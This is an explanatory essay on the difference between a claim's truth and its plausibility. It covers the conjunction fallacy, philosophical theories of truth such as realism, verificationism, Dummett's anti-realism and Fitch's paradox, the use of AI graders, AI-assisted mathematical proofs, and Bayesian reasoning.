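# Distinguishing factual truth from plausibility in evaluating answers and claims

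## What is the difference between a true claim and a plausible one?

A claim is true if it matches the facts, and plausible if it fits what the person judging it already believes. The two often go together, because people learn most of their beliefs from the world. But a claim can fit everything a listener knows and still be false, or sound absurd and still be true. Jurors, editors, doctors and scientists face this difficulty when they judge a statement that nobody has checked. So do developers of AI systems, who need to score very large numbers of answers, often without a correct answer to compare them with.

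A claim is factually true if the world is as the claim describes it. The claim that a train reached Leeds at 8:14 is true if the train reached Leeds at 8:14, even if nobody believes it or had a way to check the time. Some philosophers tie truth to evidence that somebody could in principle obtain, but the everyday notion of truth doesn't require such evidence.

A claim's plausibility depends on the person or system judging it. In *A Model of Plausibility*, Connell and Keane (2006) describe how a reader first forms a mental picture of a scenario, supplying missing links from memory, and then assesses how well the picture fits what they know. Neither stage involves checking whether the events happened. A reader told that a bottle fell off a shelf and smashed infers that the fall broke it, because bottles are fragile and shelves are high. The fit improves with each separate piece of knowledge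 that supports the inference, and worsens if the explanation becomes convoluted or the reader has to invent something the story does not mention. A balloon that lands on a pin and bursts is therefore plausible, but one that lands on a pin and melts is less so, because the reader has to suppose that the pin was very hot. Connell and Keane built a computer program based on this account that rates short scenarios from 0 to 10, and its ratings corresponded closely to those of human participants.

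A claim's plausibility depends on the evaluator's beliefs, so it differs between people and can change within one person, even though the claim's truth stays the same. For example, Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016) note that students who evaluate explanations critically may come to find scientific claims more plausible.

Philosophers make a related distinction between a definition of truth and a test of truth. A definition states what it is for a claim to be true, while a test is something people use to tell which claims are true. Plausibility could serve as a test. Its reliability depends on how often claims that fit an evaluator's beliefs are true, which varies with the beliefs and the kind of claim.

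### Four combinations

A claim can be true or false whether or not it is easy to believe. For example, a colleague who arrives late for a meeting might say "my train was late", which everyone in the room finds easy to believe, or "a swan was sitting on the track", which nobody does.

| | Things are as the claim says | Things are not as the claim says |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | "My train was late." The train stood outside the station for twenty minutes. | "My train was late." The train ran on time and the colleague overslept. |
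| **Implausible** | "A swan was sitting on the track." The driver stopped and waited for it to move. | "A swan was sitting on the track." The colleague made it up. |

Within each row, the excuse is the same and fits equally well with what the people in the room believe, so thinking about trains in general can't distinguish the honest morning from the dishonest one. Which row an excuse belongs in depends on who is listening. A signaller who deals with birds on the line every spring would find the swan unremarkable, and a colleague who had travelled on the same punctual train would not believe the first excuse.

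Closeness to the truth, which philosophers call verisimilitude, differs from both truth and plausibility. It is how near a false claim comes to being right. If a delay was twenty minutes, "nineteen minutes late" is closer to the truth than "two hours late".

### Observation and prior knowledge

Checking the facts would distinguish the two mornings. An observation is evidence produced by the particular fact in question. Seeing the train come in late is an observation, and so is reading the operator's log for that day. An observation can also be a measurement or a test result. Prior knowledge is everything an evaluator brings to a claim before seeing evidence about it. It includes general facts, such as that a third of the trains on this line run late, as well as habits of judgment and opinions about the speaker.

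A simple way to tell them apart is to ask what would have been different if the claim were false. The log for that morning would have shown another arrival time, but the statistic about the line would have been much the same. Observations can still mislead, since the station clock may be wrong or the clerk careless, and deciding how far to trust a log takes prior knowledge.

Evidence is anything that should make an evaluator more or less confident in a claim. Verification is narrower and means checking a claim against observations good enough to settle it. Evaluators often have some evidence but not enough to verify a claim, and must weigh it against what they already know. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, is a formula for doing this.

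Prior knowledge is a weaker guide to particular events than it may seem, because so many plausible things never happen. Attested events are only some of the plausible ones, as Porada (2025) points out in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, a thesis on how to test computer systems that process language. Porada uses "plausible" broadly, so that anything that occurs counts. In the narrower sense of fit with somebody's beliefs, an event can occur and still be implausible to the people who hear of it, as the swan was. In either sense, plausible claims can greatly outnumber true ones. Before the train arrives, each of the twenty minutes after 8:10 is a plausible arrival time, but the train will arrive in at most one of them, so at least nineteen of the twenty claims are false. Nearly all questions that ask for an exact date, name or figure have this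 structure.

### Plausibility and probability

Plausibility differs from probability because probabilities must obey certain rules among themselves, whereas judgments of fit need not. Both plausibility and probability depend on what the evaluator knows. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, accept that people with different knowledge may give the same event different probabilities.

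One of the simplest is the conjunction rule. The probability that A and B are both true cannot exceed the probability that A is true:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

This is because A can occur either with B or without it. The probability of A is therefore P(A and B) + P(A and not B), and the second term cannot be negative. The rule holds whether or not A and B are related.

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people follow it. They described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of these students, 85% chose the second answer. That answer cannot be right, because if 20 out of 1,000 women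 who match the description are bank tellers, at most 20 are feminist bank tellers.

The description explains the error because it fits a feminist well and a bank teller badly. The added detail therefore makes the statement match Linda better, even though it makes the statement true in fewer cases. In a version with eight statements about Linda, students' average ranking of the statements by probability correlated at 0.98 with other students' ranking of how closely she resembled a typical member of each group. When the researchers removed the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule.

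The effect was hard to remove. Some participants saw the first statement reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of them still rated the conjunction higher. When participants could bet on either statement for a hypothetical $10 prize, 56% chose the conjunction, although it could not be more likely to win. Experts made the same error in their own subject. Tversky and Kahneman asked physicians to rank the symptoms a patient with a blood clot in the lung might have, and most ranked shortness of breath together with partial paralysis above partial paralysis alone. Across five such problems, an average of 91% of the physicians' direct comparisons broke the rule. At a 1982 forecasting congress, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year, and their typical answer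 was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and their typical answer was 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the less probable story easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman note that a lawyer who adds guesses about motive may strengthen a case by making it more coherent, although such additions can only lower its probability.

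The main objection is that the participants were answering a different question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" has many meanings in ordinary speech, including "plausible". A listener who assumes the experimenter described Linda for a reason will choose a meaning that makes the description relevant. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the rule, and then asked them to explain the word "probability" to an imagined foreigner. Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical. When the researchers asked 20 other students how many women out of 200 would fit each statement, none made the error.

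Later work has not settled how much of the effect this explains. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues ran a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, using Linda and a second character called James. They found no support for the idea that ambiguous wording causes the effect, though the effect did not appear for James. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, describe an earlier experiment without a personality sketch. A single player wins by drawing a blue chip from a bag in which two of the ten chips are blue. A team of two wins only if both members draw blue, one from an identical bag and the other from a bag with eight blue chips. The team has a 16% chance of winning and the single player has a 20% chance, yet 29% of adults expected the team to win. In their own three studies, Marshall and Meins found that adults who made more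 errors of this kind also tended to make more errors about people like Linda.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that most participants judged plausibility because they took the question to be about plausibility, while Tversky and Kahneman argue that participants judged fit when they should have judged probability. On either account, the answers measured how well a statement matched a description. Added detail improved that match, even though it could only lower the probability. A long, detailed answer therefore has more ways of being wrong than a short one, and may still sound better.

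### Language models, benchmarks and graders

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, and it writes answers by repeatedly making such predictions. Its main stock of prior knowledge is its parametric knowledge, which is what it retains from training in millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. If the model reads the railway operator's log, either because a user supplies it or because the model can search for it, the model has an observation. Without one, it can answer a question about a train that ran after the cutoff only from what it knows about how trains usually run.

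What a model learns from text also differs from what is common in the world. Porada notes that people seldom write down the obvious, so text is more likely to mention a person dying than a person breathing. The resulting judgments can be erratic. Porada further trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to rate how plausible events are. It rated a chef knitting clothing as very plausible and a worker knitting a shirt as implausible.

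Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. Many benchmarks have a reference answer for each question, which their makers accept as correct, and award points for matching it. But a reference answer is itself a claim that may have been wrong when it was written or become outdated since, so agreement with it is evidence, not proof, that an answer is true.

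Familiar benchmark questions can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns choices and probabilities instead of written text, on a Linda-type question. It chose correctly in all 500 trials. They then wrote a new question with the same structure, about a person who holds an occupation and may also belong to an activist group. Jev chose wrongly in all 500 trials, with an average confidence above 94%. In 15,000 further responses to 30 such problems, it broke the conjunction rule 54% of the time. The original problem has been famous for decades, so Jev may have succeeded on it more because it was familiar than because Jev can apply the rule generally, although the experiment did not isolate the cause.

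People cannot grade every answer that language models produce, so researchers now give much of this work to a grader, a language model that scores answers. Many papers call it an LLM (large language model) judge. A grader may receive a reference answer or documents that bear on the question. Often it receives only the question and the answer, like the colleagues in the meeting room who have heard about the train but have not seen the log. When can an evaluator judge whether a claim is true by how well it fits what the evaluator already believes?

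## Can a claim be true if nobody can observe whether it is?

People often rely on plausibility because they cannot check a claim, and sometimes nobody can check it. Suppose someone claims that a goods train passed a closed station at 8:14 one morning in 1931. The platform was empty, the driver has since died, and the signal box burned down with its log inside. It is natural to think the train either passed at 8:14 or did not, even though nobody can now find out which. Some philosophers have doubted whether every such claim must be true or false.

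It is easy to confuse a thesis about knowledge with one about truth. The first is that nobody can know when the train passed without evidence that traces back to the event. The second is that a claim is not true if no possible observation could support it. Someone can accept that the time is now unknowable and still hold that the train passed at some particular time, so it takes a further argument to get from "nobody can check this" to "there is no truth about this".

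### Realism

Realists hold that a claim can be true even if nobody could ever find evidence for it. They usually also accept bivalence, the principle that every claim is either true or false. For a realist, the claim about the goods train has been true or false since 1931, and the fire destroyed only the means of finding out which. People can be realists about one subject and not another, for example about the past but not about numbers.

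The British philosopher Michael Dummett developed the best-known objection. He argued that understanding a sentence must show in how people use it, and that their use can show only that they recognise evidence for or against it. Realists think speakers also grasp what would make a sentence true even when no evidence could be found. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* illustrates the difficulty with colours. Suppose that overnight everything yellow turned orange and everything orange turned yellow, while a change in people's minds made each thing look as it had before. If the words kept their meanings, people would make false statements about colour without noticing, and those statements would still serve every purpose they had before. Dummett concluded that truth of this kind would no longer be connected to practice.

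A realist can reply that people learn words in situations they can check and then combine them to describe situations they can't. Someone who understands "train", "passed" and "8:14" understands the claim about 1931 without knowing how to test it. The realist can also accept that an undetectable error is possible, since that is part of what realism means. Dummett granted that realism is the more intuitive view, but thought realists needed to explain what it is to know that an uncheckable sentence is true and instead took it for granted.

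### Ayer's verification principle

A. J. Ayer presented the ideas of the logical positivists of the 1920s and 1930s to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He argued that a sentence has factual meaning only if observation could bear on it. Except in logic, mathematics and definitions, he considered a sentence that fails this test to be nonsense, and so neither true nor false.

Ayer counted a claim as verifiable in principle if he knew what observation would settle it, even if nobody could make that observation in practice. In 1936 no rocket could reach the far side of the moon, but Ayer knew what a traveller there would have to see to settle whether it had mountains. By contrast, he could conceive of no observation that would settle whether "the Absolute", a term from metaphysics, undergoes evolution and progress.

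The principle proved difficult to state precisely. In its strong form, it says that a sentence is meaningful only if some set of observations would prove it. Ayer rejected this version because no finite number of observations proves a general law such as "arsenic is poisonous". The University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011) considers the obvious revisions. If a sentence is meaningful only when observations could disprove it, then "there is at least one red swan" is excluded, because a red swan might always turn up somewhere else. If it is enough that observations could either prove or disprove a sentence, "for every question, there is an answer" is still excluded. Proving it would require checking every question, and disproving it would require checking every possible answer to one of them.

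Ayer therefore adopted a weak form, which requires only that some observation be relevant to a sentence's truth. According to EBSCO's *Language, Truth, and Logic by Alfred Jules Ayer*, this was meant to admit both scientific generalisations and claims about the past. Ayer defined a sentence as meaningful if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises do not imply alone. Isaiah Berlin showed that this definition makes every sentence meaningful. For example, "the Absolute is lazy" and the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red" together imply "this is red". The premise alone does not imply this, so "the Absolute is lazy" counts as meaningful.

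In the 1946 edition Ayer restricted the extra premises to sentences that were true by definition or had themselves passed the test. The logician Alonzo Church found a way round this too. Let *p*, *q* and *r* be observation sentences, none of which implies another, and let *s* be any sentence, even a nonsensical one. Church built the compound

(not-*p* and *q*) or (*r* and not-*s*)

Adding *p* rules out the left side and leaves *r*, an observation that *p* alone does not imply, so the compound passes the test. Adding *s* instead rules out the right side and leaves *q*. If the compound does not already imply *q*, then *s* was needed to derive *q*, so *s* passes and counts as meaningful. If the compound does imply *q*, then so does its right side, so not-*s* together with *r* implies *q*. In that case not-*s* passes, and *s* still counts as meaningful because a sentence is meaningful if its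 negation is.

A simpler objection is that the verification principle appears to be meaningless by its own standard. No observation would show that only verifiable sentences have meaning, and the principle does not follow from what people ordinarily mean by "meaning". Ayer replied in 1946 that the principle was a definition, not a factual claim. This removes the contradiction but weakens the principle, because nobody else has to adopt his definition. Ayer conceded that others could choose a different criterion, though he did not think his own was arbitrary.

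### Dummett's anti-realism

Dummett's anti-realist holds that a claim's truth consists in the availability of something that would establish it. The anti-realist therefore does not assume that every claim is true or false, though Dummett did not dismiss uncheckable sentences as nonsense. He modeled this view on intuitionism, a school in the philosophy of mathematics which holds that a statement is true only if there is a proof of it. This changes which arguments are valid. Suppose that R follows if P is true and also if P is false. A realist concludes R at once, but an intuitionist must first prove or disprove P.

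Unlike mathematical claims, claims about events can become impossible to check. On an extreme version of anti-realism, a claim about the past is true only if the speaker has evidence for it now. If only the driver remembered that the goods train passed at 8:14, the claim that it did would have stopped being true when the driver died. Dummett rejected this view, arguing that meaning belongs to a community that includes people who have died. In one set of lectures, he proposed that a claim is true if "we" are or were in a position to establish it, which would cover the driver. In another, he proposed that a claim is true if someone suitably placed could have established it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the second proposal covers even times before there were people.

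These concessions bring Dummett close to realism about ordinary past events. Realists and anti-realists still disagree more sharply about claims such as "Jones was brave", said of a man who never saw combat. Ask Philosopher's *Michael Dummett's 'Truth'* (2017) describes Dummett's use of this example in a 1959 article to ask whether there could be a truth here that nobody can ever know, perhaps about Jones's brain or about what would have happened in other circumstances. A realist might say yes, while an anti-realist sees no guarantee that there is an answer.

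### Peirce and the coherence theorists

Some theories define truth as what people would believe under better conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that truth is what inquirers would agree on at the limit of inquiry. Everyone alive today could be wrong under this definition, so it does not equate truth with what seems plausible now.

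The lost past is again a difficulty. If every trace of the goods train has gone, further research may never lead anyone to agree that it arrived at 8:14 or at any other time. Peirce answered that nobody can know in advance that a question would stay unanswered if inquiry went on long enough. That is a fair reason not to give up early, and historians do sometimes recover facts that seemed lost. But it does not show that inquiry would recover every fact, and a realist will add that the train's arrival time never depended on whether inquiry would recover it.

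Coherence theories come closest to treating plausibility as truth. On these theories, a belief is true if it belongs to a system of beliefs that fit together and support one another. Bertrand Russell objected that a false belief can also belong to such a system. His example was the claim that Bishop Stubbs, who died in his bed, was hanged for murder. One could make this claim fit by changing enough other beliefs. Coherence theorists reply that the system must consist of the beliefs people actually hold, or those they would hold at the end of inquiry. The first version makes truth depend on what people happen to believe, and the second has the same problem with lost facts as Peirce's theory. On either version, fitting one listener's beliefs isn't enough to make a claim true, so even a coherence theorist can call an excuse false when the listener finds it plausible.

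### Fitch's argument

Ayer, Dummett and Peirce each seem committed to the idea that every truth can be known. In 1963, the logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof that challenges this idea. An anonymous referee had sent him the proof in 1945, and sixty years later scholars identified the referee as Church.

The proof uses a claim such as "the train passed at 8:14, and nobody ever knows that it did". This could well be true, but nobody could know it, because anyone who learned that the train passed at 8:14 would make the second half false.

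In the proof, K*p* means that somebody, at some time, knows that *p*, and ◇ means "it is possible that". The proof tests the assumption that every truth can be known, or in symbols, for every *p*, if *p* then ◇K*p*.

1. Suppose there is a truth that nobody ever knows: *p* and not-K*p*.
2. Apply the assumption to this whole statement: if (*p* and not-K*p*), then ◇K(*p* and not-K*p*).
3. From lines 1 and 2, it is possible to know the statement: ◇K(*p* and not-K*p*).
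4. Now suppose that somebody does know it: K(*p* and not-K*p*).
5. A person who knows that two things are both true knows each of them: K*p*, and K(not-K*p*).
6. People can know only what is true, so the second part of line 5 gives not-K*p*. This leaves K*p* and not-K*p*.
7. Line 6 is a contradiction, so the supposition in line 4 is false: not-K(*p* and not-K*p*).
8. Lines 4 to 7 relied only on logic and the nature of knowledge, so line 7 is true necessarily.
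9. It is therefore impossible to know the statement: not-◇K(*p* and not-K*p*). This contradicts line 3.
10. If every truth can be known, the supposition in line 1 must be false, so there is no truth that nobody ever knows.
11. Every truth is therefore known by somebody at some time: for every *p*, if *p* then K*p*.

Hardly anyone accepts line 11, because it would mean that somebody, at some time, knows the number of leaves on every tree that ever stood. The philosopher Timothy Williamson calls the result an embarrassment for anti-realists but not a paradox, since it was never common sense that every truth can be known. Others find it puzzling that such a short proof should erase the difference between what people could know and what they do know.

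One response is to change the logic. Intuitionists do not accept that "it is not the case that not-*p*" implies *p*, which the step from line 10 to line 11 requires. They can conclude only that if *p* is true, then it is not the case that nobody ever knows it. Dummett eventually embraced this as the best statement of his view. But it still implies that if nobody ever knows that the train passed at 8:14, then it did not pass at 8:14, which is hard to believe. The same reasoning rules out the existence of a claim that people never settle either way. Williamson showed that an intuitionist can still consistently say "not every claim is settled", because in intuitionistic logic this does not imply that some particular claim is unsettled. Jonathan Kvanvig asks why anyone should prefer this wording to the ordinary one.

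Others assume only that certain truths can be known. Neil Tennant limits the assumption to claims that somebody could know without contradiction, which excludes the statement in line 1. Dummett at one point limited it to "basic" claims and built up the truth of complex claims from those. Critics call such restrictions ad hoc. Tennant answers that the real dispute with realists is about ordinary subjects, and that we learn little about those subjects from a truth that is unknowable for purely logical reasons.

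Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno reply with a version of the argument that avoids the excluded statement. They assume that a claim is true exactly when it can be known, and that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Suppose that *p* is true but unknown. Since *p* is true, it is possible to know *p*, and so it is possible to know that somebody knows *p*. But if that can be known, it is true, so somebody does know *p*, which contradicts the supposition. An anti-realist can reject the assumption about knowing that one knows, but Brogaard and Salerno have other versions that don't use it.

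Dorothy Edgington avoids this problem by distinguishing the situation in which someone knows something from the situation they know about. If a photographer had been standing on the platform in 1931, she might have worked out that the train would have passed unseen without her. In that situation, which never arose, she would know something about the actual one. Williamson objects that it is unclear how the photographer could single out our situation from others she might imagine, since nothing in our world affects hers. Edgington replies that the two situations can share a history until they diverge.

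According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers still disagree about whether Fitch's proof goes wrong, and if so, where. The proof challenges the principle that every truth can be known, but it supports realism less than it may seem to. The statement it shows to be unknowable is a compound one, such as "the train passed at 8:14 and nobody knows that it did." Someone on the platform could have known the simple claim that the train passed at 8:14, so the proof does not show that a simple claim can be true without any possible evidence for it.

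### The sea battle

Claims about the future raise a separate problem because the event has not happened yet. In *On Interpretation*, Aristotle considers the claim that there will be a sea battle tomorrow. He argues that if the claim is already true today, the battle must happen, and if it is already false, the battle cannot happen. The same reasoning applies to every other future event, so there would be no point in deliberating about what to do. But deliberation does make a difference, and some things could go either way, such as whether a coat is cut in half or wears out first.

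On the most common reading, Aristotle concludes that neither "there will be a battle" nor "there will not" is true yet, although it is already certain that one or the other will happen. He adds that one of them may be "more likely to be true than the other" without actually being true. A prediction can therefore be highly plausible before it is true or false. By contrast, a person may not know whether there was a battle yesterday, but yesterday's events have already made the claim that there was one true or false.

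The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz turned this idea into a formal system to defend free will. Kachi's *Was Łukasiewicz Wrong?* quotes his example, a prediction that he would be in Warsaw at midday on a certain date the following year. Łukasiewicz took the prediction to be neither true nor false when he made it. In 1920 he gave such claims a third truth value, "possible", written as ½, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If a claim has the value *v*, its negation has the value 1 − *v*. Two claims joined by "or" take the higher of their values, and two joined by "and" take the lower.

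Under these rules, if "there will be a sea battle" has the value ½, so does its negation, and therefore so does "there will be a sea battle or there will not", which Aristotle thought was certain. "There will be a sea battle and there will not" also has the value ½, although it contradicts itself.

Łukasiewicz used the third value for claims that he thought the world itself had not yet settled. The "not enough information" labels in some benchmarks instead record a lack of evidence. The third value is also different from a probability. Łukasiewicz later proposed a system with infinitely many values between 0 and 1 and compared them to degrees of probability, but they combine differently. If "there will be a battle" has the value 0.7 in that system, then "there will or will not be a battle" also has the value 0.7, whereas its probability is 1.

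Later logicians tried to keep "battle or no battle" true. Supervaluationists count a prediction as true only if it comes true in every possible future. Every possible future either contains a battle or doesn't, so the combined claim is true even though neither half is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* tests this view with a bet on a horse called Frisco. Halfway through the race a friend says, "Frisco will win", and Frisco does. The bettor would naturally say afterwards that the friend was right. But on the supervaluationist account, the remark was not true when the friend made it, because Frisco could still have lost.

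The medieval philosopher William of Ockham offered a simpler solution. A prediction is true if it matches what will happen, even if something else could have happened. The friend's remark was true because Frisco won, even though Frisco could have lost. On this view, the first step of Aristotle's argument, from "it is true" to "it cannot fail to happen", fails, and ordinary logic stays intact. But the view requires that one of the possible futures is already the actual one, and critics ask how the others can still be open. Forecasters can work with either view, since they score a prediction after the event, when it has the same truth value on both views.

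### Kinds of unobserved claim

The theories differ most on claims that nobody could check from any position. The table applies each theory to five kinds of claim that an evaluator may have to judge without an observation. Some entries cover a case the theory's founder did not discuss.

| Kind of claim | Realism | Ayer's weak principle | Dummett | Peirce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost past:** the goods train passed at 8:14 in 1931. | True or false | Meaningful, because observations would have been relevant | True if someone suitably placed could have established it | True if inquiry would lead to agreement on it, which is doubtful once every trace has gone |
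| **Future:** the first train next New Year's Day will be late. | True or false already, unless the future is an exception | Meaningful, because people can watch for the train | No guarantee that it is true or false yet | True if inquirers would come to agree on it |
| **Private experience:** a passenger had a headache and told nobody. | True or false | Meaningful, because the passenger's behaviour would be relevant | True if the passenger's own position counts as suitable for establishing it | True if inquirers would agree on it, which is doubtful if the passenger left no sign of it |
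| **Counterfactual:** Jones would have been brave in combat. | True or false if something about Jones settles it | Meaningful if evidence about Jones's character is relevant | No guarantee that it is true or false | True only if evidence about Jones would bring inquirers to agree |
| **Out of this evaluator's reach:** today's train reached Leeds at 8:14, according to a log in a locked office. | True or false | Meaningful | True or false, because someone can check | True if inquirers who opened the office would agree on it |

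A coherence theorist would judge each of the five claims by whether it belongs to the favoured system of beliefs. That system might contain neither the claim about Jones nor its denial.

Realists also disagree about counterfactual claims. Some think a fact about Jones's character or brain settles how he would have behaved. Others think nothing does. In that case, the claim about Jones may not be true, even though realism is correct about trains and battles.

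The last row matters most in practice, because evaluators often lack evidence that somebody else has. For example, the clerk in Leeds can see the log while a colleague in the meeting room cannot. None of these theories makes the truth of the claim depend on what a particular evaluator can observe, so being unable to see the log is no reason to call the claim false or to deny that it has a truth value. The evaluator doesn't know whether the claim is true, and prior knowledge may or may not be enough to settle the question.

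## How far can prior knowledge settle a claim without an observation?

Prior knowledge settles some claims completely. Anyone can know without checking a station log that a train which arrived before 8:14 also arrived before 8:20. Philosophers call such knowledge a priori, meaning that its justification does not depend on observation. People need experience to learn what the words mean, but once they understand the sentence, they can work out that it is true. Most examples come from logic and mathematics. Whether the train did arrive before 8:14 is an empirical question. Prior knowledge usually makes an answer to such a question more or less probable without settling it.

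### Proofs and conjectures

In a mathematical proof, each step follows by a fixed rule from the axioms or from earlier steps, so if the axioms are true, the conclusion must be true. Until someone proves a claim, it is a conjecture, and experts can only judge how plausible it is. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped settle two conjectures that most experts had believed, and one turned out to be true and the other false.

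The false one was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has *n* switches, each on or off, and a list of conditions such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 8 is on". The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes up to 2^n steps, so each extra switch doubles the work. According to the hypothesis, there is a number *c* greater than zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow traces the hypothesis to a 1999 paper by Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi in his post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Researchers later used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

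In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the hypothesis. The model's method takes 2^(n log log n / √log n) steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors. As n grows, log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so the method eventually takes fewer steps than 2^(cn) for any positive c. The announcement came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Experts had given modest reasons for believing the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), published after the refutation, gives the reasons that Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, had set out about two years earlier. Many people had failed to find a much faster method for 3-SAT, but he did not count this as mathematical evidence, and otherwise he had only his opinion. He had a better reason for believing a related conjecture, P ≠ NP,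 which implies that no method solves 3-SAT in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of *n*. If such a method existed, every problem whose solutions are easy to check would also be easy to solve. He wished for a similar argument for the Exponential Time Hypothesis but doubted that one was possible. Of four assumptions of this kind that he favoured, three turned out to be false and one true.

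Four cases are too few to measure how reliable such judgments are, and some experts had been careful. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident in a stronger version of the hypothesis. But he thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon, and they did not do so for ten years.

Running the new method on a computer would not have shown that the hypothesis was false. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the method tries every possibility on any puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Every trial that anyone could run would therefore have fitted the hypothesis, and only a proof could show what happens on larger puzzles. Many claims that researchers had derived from the hypothesis have now lost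 their support, but as Fortnow notes, that does not make them false.

The true conjecture was the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Computers had checked trillions of these points and found all of them on the line, but there are infinitely many, so the next one could always have been elsewhere. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

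Nobody could read a proof of that length in a day, but computers could check it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), specialists had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several independent programs accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files also found no errors.

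People's confidence in this proof therefore rests partly on observations of computers and on trust in other people's reports, even though the theorem is pure mathematics. Such trust was already common with proofs written by people. Fortnow says in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise, and that for some famous results he gave up on following every step and trusted others who had read the proofs. His assumption suits the Riemann hypothesis well, because claimed proofs of it appear every year and almost all are wrong, as Maier notes. Torres writes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that a 940-page draft proof by a human author appeared on the same day as Alpöge's, and that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Both proofs reached a conclusion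 that most mathematicians already believed, so its plausibility could not show which proof was sound.

### Bayes' rule

For empirical claims, Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. If H is the claim and E is the evidence, then

P(H given E) / P(not-H given E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E given H) / P(E given not-H)]

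The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which come from the evaluator's prior knowledge. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely this evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Their product is the posterior odds.

A problem from Tversky and Kahneman's research shows why both prior knowledge and observation matter. A taxi hits someone at night and drives away. In this city, 85% of taxis are blue and 15% are green. A witness says the taxi was green, and tests show that the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time in such conditions. How likely is it that the taxi was green?

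The prior odds that the taxi was green are 15 to 85, or 3 to 17. The witness would say "green" 80% of the time if the taxi were green and 20% of the time if it were blue, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The posterior odds are therefore 12 to 17, so the probability that the taxi was green is 12/29, or about 41%. Of 100 taxis in the city's proportions, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 green ones green and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 blue ones green, which also gives 12 out of 29.

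Most people answer 80%, ignoring how rare green taxis are. Someone who considered only the city's taxis would answer 15%. The calculation is simple, but the choice of prior can be disputed. The prior should be the share of green taxis among those that might have been on that road at that hour. If the green company worked mostly at night, 15% would be too low.

Bayes' rule also explains why the failed search for a fast 3-SAT method was weak evidence that none exists. The search would have failed if there were no such method, but it might also have failed if the method were very hard to find, so the likelihood ratio was not far above 1. But a flawed proof would almost never pass several independent checkers, so the likelihood ratio for Alpöge's proof was large enough to outweigh the poor record of earlier attempts.

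### Price's lottery

A report can also be credible when the event it describes is very unlikely. Richard Price, the eighteenth-century minister who arranged the publication of Bayes's essay on probability, observed that people readily believe a newspaper's report of a lottery result. Any particular result is far less likely than a newspaper error, yet nobody thinks it foolish to believe the report.

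Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles*, works through an example with a million tickets and a newspaper that gets such results wrong 1% of the time. The newspaper reports that ticket 271828 won. There are two ways in which this report could have come about:

- The ticket won and the newspaper got it right. The probability is 0.000001 × 0.99 = 0.00000099.
- Another ticket won, the newspaper made a mistake, and the mistake happened to produce this number. The probability is 0.999999 × 0.01 × 1/999,999 = 0.00000001.

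It is 99 times as likely that the ticket won and its number was printed correctly as that its number was printed by mistake, so the report is 99% likely to be true. The ticket had only a tiny chance of winning, but its number had an even smaller chance of being printed by mistake, because a mistake could have produced any of 999,999 wrong numbers. This doesn't settle whether 99% is enough to assert that the ticket won.

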